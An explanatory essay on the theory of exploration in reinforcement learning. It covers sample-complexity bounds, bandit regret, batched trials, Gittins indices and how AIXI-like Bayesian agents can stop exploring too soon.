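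The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can tell which one it is in, and that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The number of actions the agent needs to take also depends on how long a good policy takes to produce its rewards, on the permitted error and on the permitted chance of failure. With discounted rewards, the agent only has to find a policy that is nearly the best from the state it has reached, so an early disaster that reduces the rewards it can still get also lowers the standard it has to meet.

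AIXI's setting doesn't satisfy these conditions, because every history is a new situation. But AIXI discards programs that contradict its history, so if it is sure that doors don't change, it never has reason to test the same door twice. If the correct door alternated between left and right, AIXI might guess the pattern after a few rooms and make no further mistakes.

Thompson sampling has a guarantee that covers environments like AIXI's, but it is weaker. Aslanides and colleagues describe it as asymptotic: the agent's average shortfall from the best behaviour shrinks to zero as time goes on. The guarantee has no deadline. (They also describe agents that add bursts of exploration to AIXI, with a guarantee of the same kind.)

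Polynomial bounds can also be useless in practice. Kearns and Singh require a number of visits to each state that grows as

$$\left(\frac{N\,T\,G}{\varepsilon}\right)^{4},$$

where $N$ is the number of states, $T$ is the number of steps the agent plans ahead, $G$ is the highest possible return and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. Ignore the other factors, and take 20 states, 20 steps, a highest return of 1 and an error of 0.1. The formula then gives $4000^4$, or about 256 trillion visits per state. That is over a hundred million times as many steps as the coin tosser needs for the whole chain!

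The bound is so large because it has to cover far messier environments, such as ones where the same door doesn't always lead to the same room, and because Kearns and Singh made no serious attempt to tighten it. They acknowledged that it was too large for them to claim practical relevance, and expected much better performance on natural problems. The bound still grows polynomially, so with enough states it is smaller than the coin tosser's exponential time. With 100 states and 100 steps, the formula gives $10^{20}$ visits per state, while a coin tosser in a chain of 100 rooms would need about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ steps.

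### Where random exploration is good enough

The chain is hard for a coin tosser because one mistake undoes all its progress. Suppose instead that the wrong door leads back only one room, or in room 1 leaves the agent where it is. Let $h_k$ be the average number of steps from first entering room $k$ to first entering the next. After a wrong choice in room $k$, the agent has to get through room $k-1$ again, so $h_k = h_{k-1} + 2$. Since $h_1 = 2$, the total for 20 rooms is $2 + 4 + \dots + 40 = 420$ steps. An agent with a memory needs 39.5 steps on average and at most 59. The coin tosser now takes about eleven times as many steps on average as the agent with a memory, compared with nearly 17,000 times as many in the original chain.

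*When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (Liu and Brunskill, 2018) gives general conditions under which random exploration is efficient. An agent that acts at random for a fixed period and then exploits what it has learned needs only polynomially many steps if a random walk would visit every state reasonably often in the long run and no narrow bottleneck separates one part of the environment from the rest. The first condition holds if every move between two states has an equally likely move back, as in most simple grid mazes.

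In the original chain, a random walk spends half as much of its time in each room as in the one before. Liu and Brunskill see a similar structure in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari video game in which death returns the player to a starting point. Simple random exploration does badly there but well at *Pong*, a table-tennis video game. They argue that *Pong* roughly satisfies their symmetry condition because a player can return the ball at any angle. They ignore the ball's speed and treat everything between two hits as a single state, so their explanation is plausible but not proven.

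Rewards matter as well as the layout. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) analysed agents that usually take the action that looks best but add some randomness. The best-known rule of this kind is *epsilon-greedy*, which takes a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$, such as 5%.

One of their examples is a maze whose goal is 13 steps away, with no time for a detour. If only the goal gives a reward, the number of attempts an epsilon-greedy agent needs can grow like $A^{13}$, where $A$ is the number of available moves. With four moves, that is about 67 million. If there is also a small reward, or breadcrumb, every three steps along the way, the agent has to get only three moves right by luck to reach the next reward. The exponent falls from 13 to 3, and $4^3$ is 64. (The full bounds have other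 factors, which also depend on $\varepsilon$.) But breadcrumbs that lead to the wrong corner can make the agent settle there, and finding the goal then takes exponentially long again.

Dann and colleagues measure the difficulty by how much a better policy would improve the agent's return and how often the agent's random deviations produce the experience that would reveal the improvement. Their measure, the *myopic exploration gap* $\alpha$, is the improvement in return divided by $\sqrt{c}$, where $c$ is larger the more rarely the agent gets that experience. The number of attempts the agent makes with a poor policy grows at most as $1/\alpha^2$, apart from some other factors, and they constructed problems where it grows that fast. If actions affect only the immediate reward and not the next situation, $c$ is at most $A/\varepsilon$, where $A$ is the number of actions. For two actions and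 an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, that is 20, so the agent loses little by exploring at random.

Practitioners had good reasons to keep using random exploration. It is easy to program, works on many problems they care about, and fits easily into training a neural network. Directed methods with strong guarantees are much harder to combine with large networks. As Dann and colleagues explain, the known ones require either solving optimisation problems for which there is no known efficient method or sampling from very complicated distributions. Aslanides and colleagues wrote in 2017 that, with few exceptions, the state of the art had not moved past epsilon-greedy. A directed method can need fewer trials and still use more computation overall if simulating each trial takes little computation and choosing what to try takes a lot.

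### Starting from a pretrained language model

A learner doesn't have to start out equally likely to try every option. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which is called *pretraining*, and many then use reinforcement learning to improve its answers. Pretraining makes some answers much more likely than others, which strongly affects how long the model takes to find a good one.

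The chain shows how large the effect can be. If an agent without a memory picks the right door with probability $p$ in every room, it needs an average of

$$\frac{p^{-20} - 1}{1 - p}$$

steps. At $p = 0.5$ this is the familiar 2,097,150. At $p = 0.9$ it is about 72, fewer than the agent with a memory needs on average if it starts with no idea which doors are right. At $p = 0.1$ it is about $10^{20}$. Good habits can therefore make random exploration cheap, and bad ones can make it hopeless.

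Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, studied this for language models. In their setting, the learner can sample responses from a pretrained model and have some of them scored, for example by a person or a program that checks proofs. They count sampled and scored responses separately because scoring may take much more time or money than sampling.

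Their measure of a good start is the *coverage coefficient*:

$$C = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the pretrained model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi^{*}(y \mid x)$ is its probability under the best policy. The objective penalises the best policy for moving too far from the pretrained model. If the best policy gives a particular proof half the time and the pretrained model gives it once in a million attempts, $C$ is at least 500,000. In the example of the 20 rooms, if we count a whole sequence of doors as one response, $C$ is about a million for the coin tosser and about 8 for the agent with $p = 0.9$.

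Earlier theoretical work showed that a common training method, which samples responses from the current model and reinforces those that score well, may need about $C$ scored responses. Researchers had also developed a method that deliberately seeks informative responses and needs far fewer, even if coverage is poor, but nobody knew how to run it efficiently.

Foster and colleagues proved that any algorithm in their framework must sample about $C$ responses in the worst case, up to a limit set by the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs few scored responses, and the number of responses it samples is polynomial in $C$. It samples extra responses from the pretrained model to narrow down what is worth trying. They also showed that changing the training objective alone can't achieve the same efficiency.

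Poor pretraining therefore doesn't necessarily require many more scored responses, but it does require more computation. Using computation in place of extra scored responses is worthwhile if each score requires a laboratory experiment. The theorems cover a simplified class of models, roughly those in which learning changes only the last layer of the network, so they don't establish that current systems can make this substitution.

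Foster and colleagues also found that, under further assumptions, a learner can explore a response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The computation then depends on the coverage of each token rather than of the whole response. The agent with a memory has a similar advantage in the chain, because it faces 20 separate choices between two doors, while the coin tosser has to guess one sequence in a million.

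### The objection without randomness

George3d6's third premise, that each insight is expensive, has less support if exploration isn't assumed to be random. Anyone who estimates the number of trials a discovery takes by imagining blind search may overestimate it by a factor of about eleven, as in the corridor where a mistake sets the agent back one room, or by a factor of thousands, as in the chain. Pretraining and better planning can reduce the number of trials further.

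But even an agent with a perfect memory will make ten mistakes on average in the 20 rooms if it starts with no idea which doors are right, because what it learns in one room doesn't tell it which door to choose in the next. If each mistake cost 20 million dollars, the agent would spend an average of 200 million, which is close to George3d6's guess at the cost of an interesting insight. His restated objection, that well-chosen experiments are still too slow or too expensive, also depends on how many trials a well-directed learner needs and how much time and money each one takes, rather than on whether exploration is random.

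## The number of trials that no learner can avoid

A learner can't reduce the number of trials it needs below a certain minimum, however well it chooses them. This gives George3d6's third premise some support, but the minimum varies widely. Among a million possibilities, a learner may need half a million trials in one world and 20 in another.

### A million boxes

Suppose a prize is in one of 1,048,576 ($2^{20}$) boxes, each equally likely, and a learner can find it only by opening boxes one at a time. A learner that never opens the same box twice needs about half a million openings on average. The order makes no difference, because every unopened box is equally likely to hold the prize. A learner that opens boxes at random and forgets which ones it has opened needs about a million. Memory reduces the average by only a factor of two here, compared with a factor of thousands in the 20-room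 chain.

Now suppose the learner can ask whether the prize is in any group of boxes it chooses. It asks about half of the boxes, keeps the half with the prize, and repeats this until one box remains, which takes 20 questions. No learner can guarantee success with fewer, because 19 yes-or-no answers have only 524,288 possible combinations, too few to give each box its own.

Each of these questions gives one bit of information. Opening the first box gives about 0.00002 bits on average, because the box is almost certain to be empty.

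Which questions a learner can ask depends on the world. A lock with six dials of ten digits each has a million combinations. If it opens when all six digits are right and otherwise gives no sign, a burglar needs half a million attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it and all the dials before it are right, 60 attempts are always enough, at most ten per dial. An intelligent burglar can exploit the clicks, but she can't make a silent lock click. She might think of drilling it, and finding a new kind of question is one way intelligence can reduce the number of trials. Similarly, the number of experiments scientists need to settle cause and effect depends partly on how many variables they can set at once.

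### Noisy results

Opening a box shows whether the prize is in it, but most experiments are less conclusive because their results vary from trial to trial. Suppose an old drug cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 60%. In a small study, the old drug may well cure more patients by chance. The table shows about how many patients need to take each drug to keep the probability of this misleading result down to a chosen error rate.

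| Cure rates | Error rate 5% | Error rate 1% | Error rate one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 130 | 270 | 1,100 |
| 50% and 51% | 13,500 | 27,000 | 113,000 |
| 50% and 50.1% | 1.35 million | 2.7 million | 11.3 million |

Making the difference ten times smaller multiplies the number of patients by a hundred. Cutting the error rate from 5% to one in a million, a factor of 50,000, multiplies it by only about eight. In general, the number of trials is of the order of

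$$\frac{1}{D^2}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted error rate and $D$ is the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations of a single result. For cure rates of 50% and 60%, $D$ is about 0.2.

The square arises because the average of $n$ results is typically off by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations. Making the error ten times smaller therefore takes a hundred times as many results.

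A cleverer analysis of the data can't get round this, because the two possibilities produce overlapping evidence. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, use an argument that makes the reason precise. Imagine two worlds. In world 1, the first option averages $D$ and the second averages 0, and in world 2 it is the other way round. Results in both worlds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Any record of results that could come from one world could also come from the other, and a learner that sees the same record has to respond in the same way. Wherever the two sets of likely records overlap, its answer will therefore be wrong in one of the worlds. After $t$ trials,

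$$P_1(\text{picks the second}) + P_2(\text{picks the first}) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{-tD^2/2},$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are probabilities in worlds 1 and 2. To keep both error rates below $\delta$, a learner needs at least $(2/D^2)\ln(1/4\delta)$ trials. With $D = 0.2$ and an error rate of 1%, that is 161 trials in total. Simply comparing the two averages takes about 540, so there is some room for improvement, but only by a factor of three or so.

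The exponent $D^2/2$ is the average evidence from one trial, measured as a change in the logarithm of the odds between the two worlds. With $D = 0.2$, a typical result changes this logarithm by about 0.2, but nearly as often in the wrong direction as in the right one, so the average change towards the truth is only 0.02. Because these small gains add up in the logarithm, the chance of error falls exponentially, and each further tenfold cut in the error rate takes about the same number of extra trials.

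Since $D$ is measured relative to the noise, a chemist who halves the noise in her measurements needs only a quarter as many trials. More precise measurements won't help much if the noise comes from real differences between patients.

With more options, the learner has to search among them and gets only a noisy answer from each. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2012) restates a theorem that Shie Mannor and John Tsitsiklis proved in 2004. In the hard case, all of the $A$ options pay off half the time, except for one that pays off with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon$. Any learner that picks an option within $\varepsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1-\delta$ needs on the order of $(A/\varepsilon^2)\log(1/\delta)$ trials. The results from one option give no clue about any other, so the learner has to test each one separately.

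### The price of learning while earning

A doctor running a drug study wants to find the better drug, but also cares about the patients who get worse treatment along the way. Statisticians study this as a *bandit problem*, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A learner repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs are unknown, and learns about each one only by choosing it. The learner's *regret* is the reward it loses over $T$ choices compared with always choosing the best option.

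Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, found the lowest regret that a learner can hope for in the long run. They assumed that the learner knows the general form of the payoffs, such as a bell curve, but not the number that distinguishes one option from another. They also considered only rules whose regret grows slowly whichever option is best. This excludes a rule like "always choose the first option", which has no regret if the first option happens to be the best and a great deal otherwise. For the remaining rules,

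$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{R_T}{\ln T} \;\ge\; \sum_{i\,:\,D_i > 0} \frac{D_i}{I_i}.$$

Here $R_T$ is the regret after $T$ choices, $D_i$ is the gap between option $i$ and the best option, and $I_i$ is the average evidence that one trial of option $i$ gives against that option being as good as the best. The left side is the long-run ratio of regret to the logarithm of $T$.

For normally distributed payoffs with a standard deviation of 1, $I_i$ is $D_i^2/2$, as before, so each inferior option adds at least about $(2/D_i)\ln T$ to the regret. With two options, a gap of 0.2 and a million choices, the regret is at least about 138, which is equivalent to choosing the worse option about 690 times. With a trillion choices, both figures only double.

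Lai's *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* shows that the bound is achievable. It proposes simple rules whose regret approaches the lowest possible level as the learner makes more choices, and these rules also did very well in simulations of moderate length. They use *upper confidence bounds*, which are estimates of how good each option could plausibly be, given the results so far.

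So a learner that keeps using what it has learned loses a lot at first, and its total loss then grows very slowly. For George3d6's premise, this means a number of trials that is ruinous for an insight someone uses once can be trivial for one they use a million times.

### Worlds with states

In a bandit problem, today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's options. When it does, theorists usually model the environment as a *Markov decision process*, where the next state depends only on the present state and action. Kearns and Singh proved that a polynomial number of actions is enough to learn a Markov decision process with finitely many states. Other researchers have proved lower bounds on the number of actions needed, which apply to every possible learner.

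Lattimore and Hutter considered processes with $S$ states and $A$ actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and a discount factor $\gamma$, so that each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by $\gamma$. For any policy, they proved, there is some process in which, with probability at least $\delta$, the policy falls short of the best possible value by more than $\varepsilon$ on at least

$$\frac{c_1\, S A}{\varepsilon^2 (1-\gamma)^3}\,\log\frac{c_2}{\delta}$$

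steps. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the same for all problems, but Lattimore and Hutter left their values open, so the formula gives a rate of growth rather than a count.

The hard case is essentially a bandit problem. The agent waits in one state for a while, then moves to another where it chooses an action. Every action is equally likely to lead to a good state or a bad one, except for one that leads to the good state slightly more often. The agent stays in the good or bad state for a long time before going back to choose again. Larger versions have many such choices, each of which the agent has to learn separately.

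The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead. Increasing it from 10 to 100 raises the bound a thousandfold, partly because the largest possible return also grows tenfold, which makes a fixed error $\varepsilon$ a stricter standard. If the permitted error grows in proportion to the return, the bound rises only tenfold.

Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, studied learners that start afresh after every $H$ steps. Their example has a single slightly better course of action, which requires the agent to leave a waiting state at the right moment, follow the right branches of a tree, and then take the right action. A learner has to find one good combination among roughly $H \times S \times A$, and each attempt gives only a noisy result. The number of attempts is at least of the order of

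$$\frac{S A H^3}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

If the rules of the environment stay the same throughout each attempt, $H^3$ becomes $H^2$, because the agent no longer has to learn what each action does separately for each moment. Regularity in the environment again reduces the number of trials needed.

Free access to a simulator doesn't remove the minimum. Working with Bert Kappen, Azar and Munos (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, assumed that the learner could try any action in any state whenever it liked. Such a learner never has to walk back through rooms it knows, and it can't get stuck. To estimate the value of every action to within $\varepsilon$, it still needs a number of samples of the order of

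$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}\,\log\frac{N}{\delta},$$

where $N$ is the number of combinations of a state and an action. They also proved that this many samples is enough. A simulator may make each trial very cheap, but the learner still has to average out the noise.

The number of trials a learner needs also depends on its goal. *Optimized certainty equivalents* are a family of measures that penalise risk as well as low average reward. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) bounds the number of samples needed for some of these measures and proves that, for the rest, no number is enough in the worst case, even with a simulator. The measures in the second group in effect treat some outcomes as infinitely bad. Roughly, a learner can't rule out such an outcome by testing, because it may be too rare to have turned up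 yet.

### A million possible worlds

All these bounds assume a known set of states, but AIXI does not. *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) shows how much an agent can guarantee without that assumption.

They assumed that the true environment is one of $N$ candidates and that the agent has the full list. The candidates can be any environments at all, including ones with mistakes that the agent can't undo. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less. Their agent works by elimination:

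1. Among the candidates still in play, find the two that disagree most about the reward from some policy.
2. If the disagreement is large, follow that policy for a while and compare the actual reward with both predictions. Drop a candidate once its predictions have been too far off for too long.
3. If even the largest disagreement is small, take the action that is best according to any remaining candidate, since they all imply nearly the same rewards.

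With high probability, this agent is close to optimal on all but about

$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}$$

steps, apart from logarithmic factors. The number of steps is therefore roughly proportional to the number of candidates. No agent can do much better on every list, because some lists are like the million boxes. If candidate $k$ is a world in which only action $k$ is slightly better than the rest, testing one action provides evidence about one candidate and leaves the others as they were.

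Most lists of candidates need fewer trials than the worst case. Lattimore and colleagues point out that their bound is very weak for ordinary decision processes with finitely many states. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of states, but the number of steps an agent needs grows at most with the square of the number of states. An observation in one state gives information about a huge number of candidates at once, much like a question about half the boxes.

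An infinite list of candidates can also be manageable if a finite number of groups covers it and the candidates in each group imply nearly the same rewards. The number of groups then takes the place of $N$. The class of all computable environments, which AIXI considers, can't be covered in this way. Lattimore and colleagues state that no agent has a finite bound on the number of trials it needs that holds throughout that class, though an agent may still learn quickly in many of those environments.

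*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) notes that Solomonoff's method, by contrast, quickly learns to predict any sequence with computable probabilities, but that the corresponding results for agents that act are much weaker. A forecaster sees the same weather whether or not they take an umbrella, while an agent that acts sees only the consequences of what it did.

As with Kearns and Singh's guarantee, an early disaster lowers the standard that the agent has to meet afterwards. Lattimore and colleagues acknowledge that in some artificial environments, an agent could therefore get the best score by immediately entering a trap with no reward and no way out. They attribute this to the criterion, and a low count does not prove that an agent lost little reward while learning.

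### Many trials in few rounds

The number of trials directly affects the cost, but elapsed time depends mainly on how many trials have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Comparing the drugs that cure 50% and 60% of patients requires about 540 patients for an error rate of 1%. If each result takes six months, waiting for each one before treating the next patient would take 270 years, while treating all the patients at once would take six months.

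But the researchers don't know the size of the gap in advance, so they can't tell how large the study should be. They may pick the wrong drug if the study is too small, and they needlessly give many patients the worse drug if it is too large. Perchet and colleagues asked how much it helps to divide $T$ patients into a few batches and see the results of each batch before starting the next. Their method for two drugs is close to what doctors already do.

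1. Give each drug to half of the first batch.
2. If one drug is clearly better, give it to everybody from then on. Otherwise, divide the next batch in half again.
3. In the last batch, give everybody the drug with the better average so far, even if the difference is small.

If the batches are all equal, the first may be far too large, so Perchet and colleagues start with a small batch and make later ones larger. With a million patients and three batches, the first ends after about 2,700 patients and the second after about 139,000, ignoring logarithmic factors. The table shows the regret at the least favourable gap, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and includes a single batch for comparison.

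| Batches | Regret grows as | With a million patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $T$ | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| 3 | $T^{4/7}$ | 2,700 |
| 4 | $T^{8/15}$ | 1,600 |
| 5 | $T^{16/31}$ | 1,250 |
| one per patient | $T^{1/2}$ | 1,000 |

Perchet and colleagues proved that no method with the same number of batches can do much better. With $T$ patients, about $\log_2 \ln T$ batches are enough to match a learner that sees each result before making its next choice. That is roughly four batches for a million patients and five for a trillion.

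They compare their method with UCB2, an established method that also uses upper confidence bounds. For a study that checks patients six months after treatment, their method would take a year and a half, while UCB2 could need as many as 56 batches, or 28 years. UCB2 generally had lower regret in their simulations, but when results followed a bell curve and there were between 10,000 and 40,000 patients, five well-chosen batches did better than UCB2 did with about 50.

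*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extended these results to any number of options. It also found that a learner gains very little by choosing the size of each batch after seeing the previous results. A learner needs more batches to take full advantage of easy problems, on the order of $\ln T$, or about 14 for a million trials. When one option is much worse, a learner that sees every result drops it almost immediately, but a learner with batches has to finish the current batch first.

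A few rounds can also be enough when the aim is only to find the best option. *Best Arm Identification in Batched Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2023) presents a two-stage method for settings with many options and little time to wait, such as biological experiments. In simulations, the method performed well compared with some methods based on upper confidence bounds or Thompson sampling.

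Anyone who can afford to run trials side by side can therefore save a lot of time when comparing a fixed set of options, while barely increasing the total number of trials. But this doesn't shorten any single trial. Perchet and colleagues mention cancer studies that measure survival after three years, so four rounds of such a study would take twelve years.

Saving time takes far more attempts when one experiment has to succeed before anybody can design the next. With a single copy of the lock that clicks, a burglar needs up to 60 attempts, one after another. With ten copies, she can try every digit of a dial at once and finish in six rounds, still with 60 attempts. With a hundred copies, she can test two dials together and finish in three rounds, but this takes 300 attempts. Finishing in two rounds takes 2,000 attempts, and finishing in one takes a million. In contrast, the learner can ask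 all 20 questions about the boxes at the same time if the boxes have binary numbers, because each question can be about a different digit of the prize's number.

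## When exploring should stop, and what goes wrong either way

Suppose a doctor needs 540 patients to find out reliably which of two drugs is better, but only 600 people will ever have the disease. The full study would give 270 patients the worse drug and leave only 60 people to benefit from the answer. She would do better to stop early and accept a higher risk of choosing the wrong drug. An ideal agent also has to weigh what it loses by running a trial against the value of the answer, and even it can give up on an option that would have served it better. An agent that never completely gives up on any option avoids this problem, but if some accidents are irreversible, it will keep taking risks until it has one or can no longer have one.

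### Settling for the worse option

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who can choose between a few prices and doesn't know how well the goods will sell at each. The seller can find out only by charging a price and seeing who buys, so this is a bandit problem. Rothschild showed that even a seller who follows the best possible policy may settle on a price that isn't the best one and charge it forever. Economists call this *incomplete learning*.

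Suppose an agent can take a sure payment every round or try an uncertain option, and can switch to the sure payment at any time. The option's *Gittins index*, named after the statistician John Gittins, is the sure payment at which the agent would be indifferent between the two. The index is higher than the option's expected payoff because the agent can drop the option if it does badly. If the agent discounts later rewards at a constant rate, and trying one option reveals nothing about the others, the best policy is to always pick the option with the highest index.

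Suppose the option gives a reward of 1 or 0 in each round, and the agent starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The table shows the index for two discount factors.

| Record so far | Expected payoff of next try | Index, discount factor 0.9 | Index, discount factor 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never tried | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| One success | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| One failure | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
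| One success, one failure | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| One success, two failures | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

The last column comes from Gittins's 1979 paper, as reproduced in *Gittens Index* (2019) on the website Statistics.com. (The counts there start at one win and one loss, which here means an option that nobody has tried.)

Suppose the agent also has an option that gives a certain reward of 0.55 every round. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent tries the unknown option first, because that option's index, 0.70, is higher than 0.55. If the first try fails, the index falls to 0.50 and the agent switches to the certain reward. It never goes back, because it learns nothing new about the unknown option after switching.

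The agent has good reasons for both decisions. On the first try, it gives up 0.05 in immediate reward on average, and the information is worth about 0.66. After a failure, it expects the option to give a reward only a third of the time, so another try would give up 0.22 on average for information worth only about 0.10.

But suppose the option really pays 80% of the time. It still fails on the first try one time in five, and the agent then gives up and collects 0.55 a round forever when it could have averaged 0.80. The agent also gives up after a success followed by two failures, which happens another 3% of the time. After a single failure, the agent still estimates a 20% chance that the option is better than the sure payment, but it expects to lose more from further tries than it would gain.

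A more patient agent gives the option more chances, so it is less likely to give up on a good one. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) proves that, for very patient agents and payoffs that follow a bell curve, the index is close to an upper confidence bound. But with any fixed discount factor below 1, a long enough run of failures will make the agent stop, and even an option that pays 80% of the time can start with such a run. It has a 0.8% chance of failing on its first three tries, for example. The rules that Lai and Robbins studied never abandon an option for good, but they wanted low regret over an endless future in which late rewards count as much as early ones.

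### AIXI can also stop too soon

AIXI has far more hypotheses than the agent in this example and unlimited computing power, yet it eventually stops exploring. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) credits this result to Laurent Orseau, who in 2010 disproved Hutter's conjecture that AIXI would eventually act as well, on average, as an agent that knew its environment from the start. Orseau also showed that no other Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over all computable environments can do this. (A Bayesian agent is one that updates its prior on the evidence and maximises expected reward.) Lattimore and Hutter found this somewhat surprising, since people normally assume that such agents balance exploration and exploitation in a principled way.

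*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates this with a much simpler Bayesian agent. The agent can take a safe action that always gives a reward of 1/2, or pull a lever that gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. It assigns a probability of 1/2 to the lever never giving a reward, 1/4 to the rewards starting at step 0, 1/12 to their starting at step 1, and ever smaller probabilities to later starts. Its discount factor is 0.9, and rewards are scaled so that receiving 1 at every step has a total value of 1.

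At step 0, never touching the lever is worth 0.5. Pulling it once, and returning to the safe action if it fails, is worth

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875.$$

The agent therefore has to explore early on. Now suppose it pulls the lever at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the lever will never pay is now 102/103, and another pull at any later time is worth at most

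$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455.$$

The safe action is worth 0.5, so the agent never pulls the lever again. If the lever starts giving reward at step 150, the agent will get half of the available reward from then on. By the same arithmetic, a failed pull at step 9 would already have made it stop.

Nothing the agent sees afterwards reveals the mistake. Leike and Hutter point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own policy correctly, but generally not those of actions it doesn't take. The agent can therefore keep a false belief about the lever even if it predicts everything it sees correctly.

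### A prior that rules out all exploration

Leike and Hutter also found that the choice of prior can make this much worse. AIXI's prior gives shorter programs more weight, but a program's length depends on the programming language, or in Hutter's formula on the universal computer $U$. The choice of language hardly matters for an agent that only predicts, because changing it changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. But Leike and Hutter constructed a *dogmatic prior* that can keep an agent that acts from ever exploring.

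1. Pick any policy that a computer can carry out, such as "always press left".
2. Construct an environment that matches AIXI's ordinary expectations as long as the agent follows that policy. If the agent ever does anything else, it gets a reward of 0 for ever.
3. Give this environment a weight of $1/2$, and give all of AIXI's ordinary expectations together a weight of only $\varepsilon/2$.

While the agent follows the policy, both parts of the prior make the same predictions, so no amount of experience changes their relative weight. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the scale again makes a constant reward of 1 worth 1 in total. Departing from the policy is then worth at most

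$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, AIXI expects any action other than pressing left to yield less than 1% of the highest possible reward. It will keep pressing left as long as it expects more than 1% from doing so.

In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent gets a reward for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and the policy predicts only every third digit correctly. Guessing by coin toss would be right half the time, but AIXI sticks to the policy and is right only a third of the time. In a bandit problem, AIXI can get stuck on any option that gives some reward. An agent that cares only about the next reward doesn't get stuck when predicting digits, because threats about the future don't affect it.

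Leike and Hutter deliberately made this prior as damaging as possible, and they regard the universal computer behind it as unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that programs for an ordinary computer be easy to translate for the new one does little to exclude such computers, since with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the translation adds only seven bits. Incomplete learning can also happen with an ordinary prior. The agent that dropped the 80% option initially considered all success rates equally likely.

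Leike and Hutter trace the problem to discounting. An agent that values early rewards more has to start exploiting before it knows much, so it relies heavily on its prior and explores too little to correct the prior's mistakes. They suggest adding a separate reason to explore, which means the agent no longer always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

### Agents that never stop completely

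Lattimore and Hutter defined two standards for an agent that eventually learns to do well. Let $V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})$ be the discounted reward that an agent with policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$ after the history $h_{<t}$, and let $V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})$ be the most that any policy could expect from there. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of the class,

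$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \;\to\; 0.$$

It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of this shortfall goes to zero:

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\bigl[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<k}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<k})\bigr] \;\to\; 0.$$

If an agent's behaviour involves chance, it has to meet the standard with probability 1. Suppose one button gives a reward two thirds of the time and another gives the same reward one third of the time. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent's probability of pressing the better button has to approach 1. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes for ever, as long as the fraction of time it spends making them approaches zero.

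Cohen and colleagues describe three agents that reach one of these standards in all computable environments. Like AIXI, they are idealisations that nobody could run exactly.

- The Thompson sampling agent is weakly asymptotically optimal. It acts on each environment it draws for longer than on the one before. The probability of the true environment never falls to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it. If it draws a false environment that promises something better, it tests the promise and finds out.
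- BayesExp is also weakly asymptotically optimal. Whenever it expects to gain more information than a certain threshold, it spends a period seeking information instead of reward. The threshold falls over time, but the agent starts with only a finite amount to learn, so these periods become rarer.
- Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal if its discount factor is constant, or nearly so. It decides at random whether to explore, with a higher probability when it expects to learn more from exploring for various lengths of time.

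Simpler rules don't work in such general environments. Suppose an agent takes a random action at step $t$ with probability $1/t$, and an opportunity appears only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Even if the agent runs forever, the expected number of random actions at those steps is only $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \dots = 1$, so it may never discover the opportunity.

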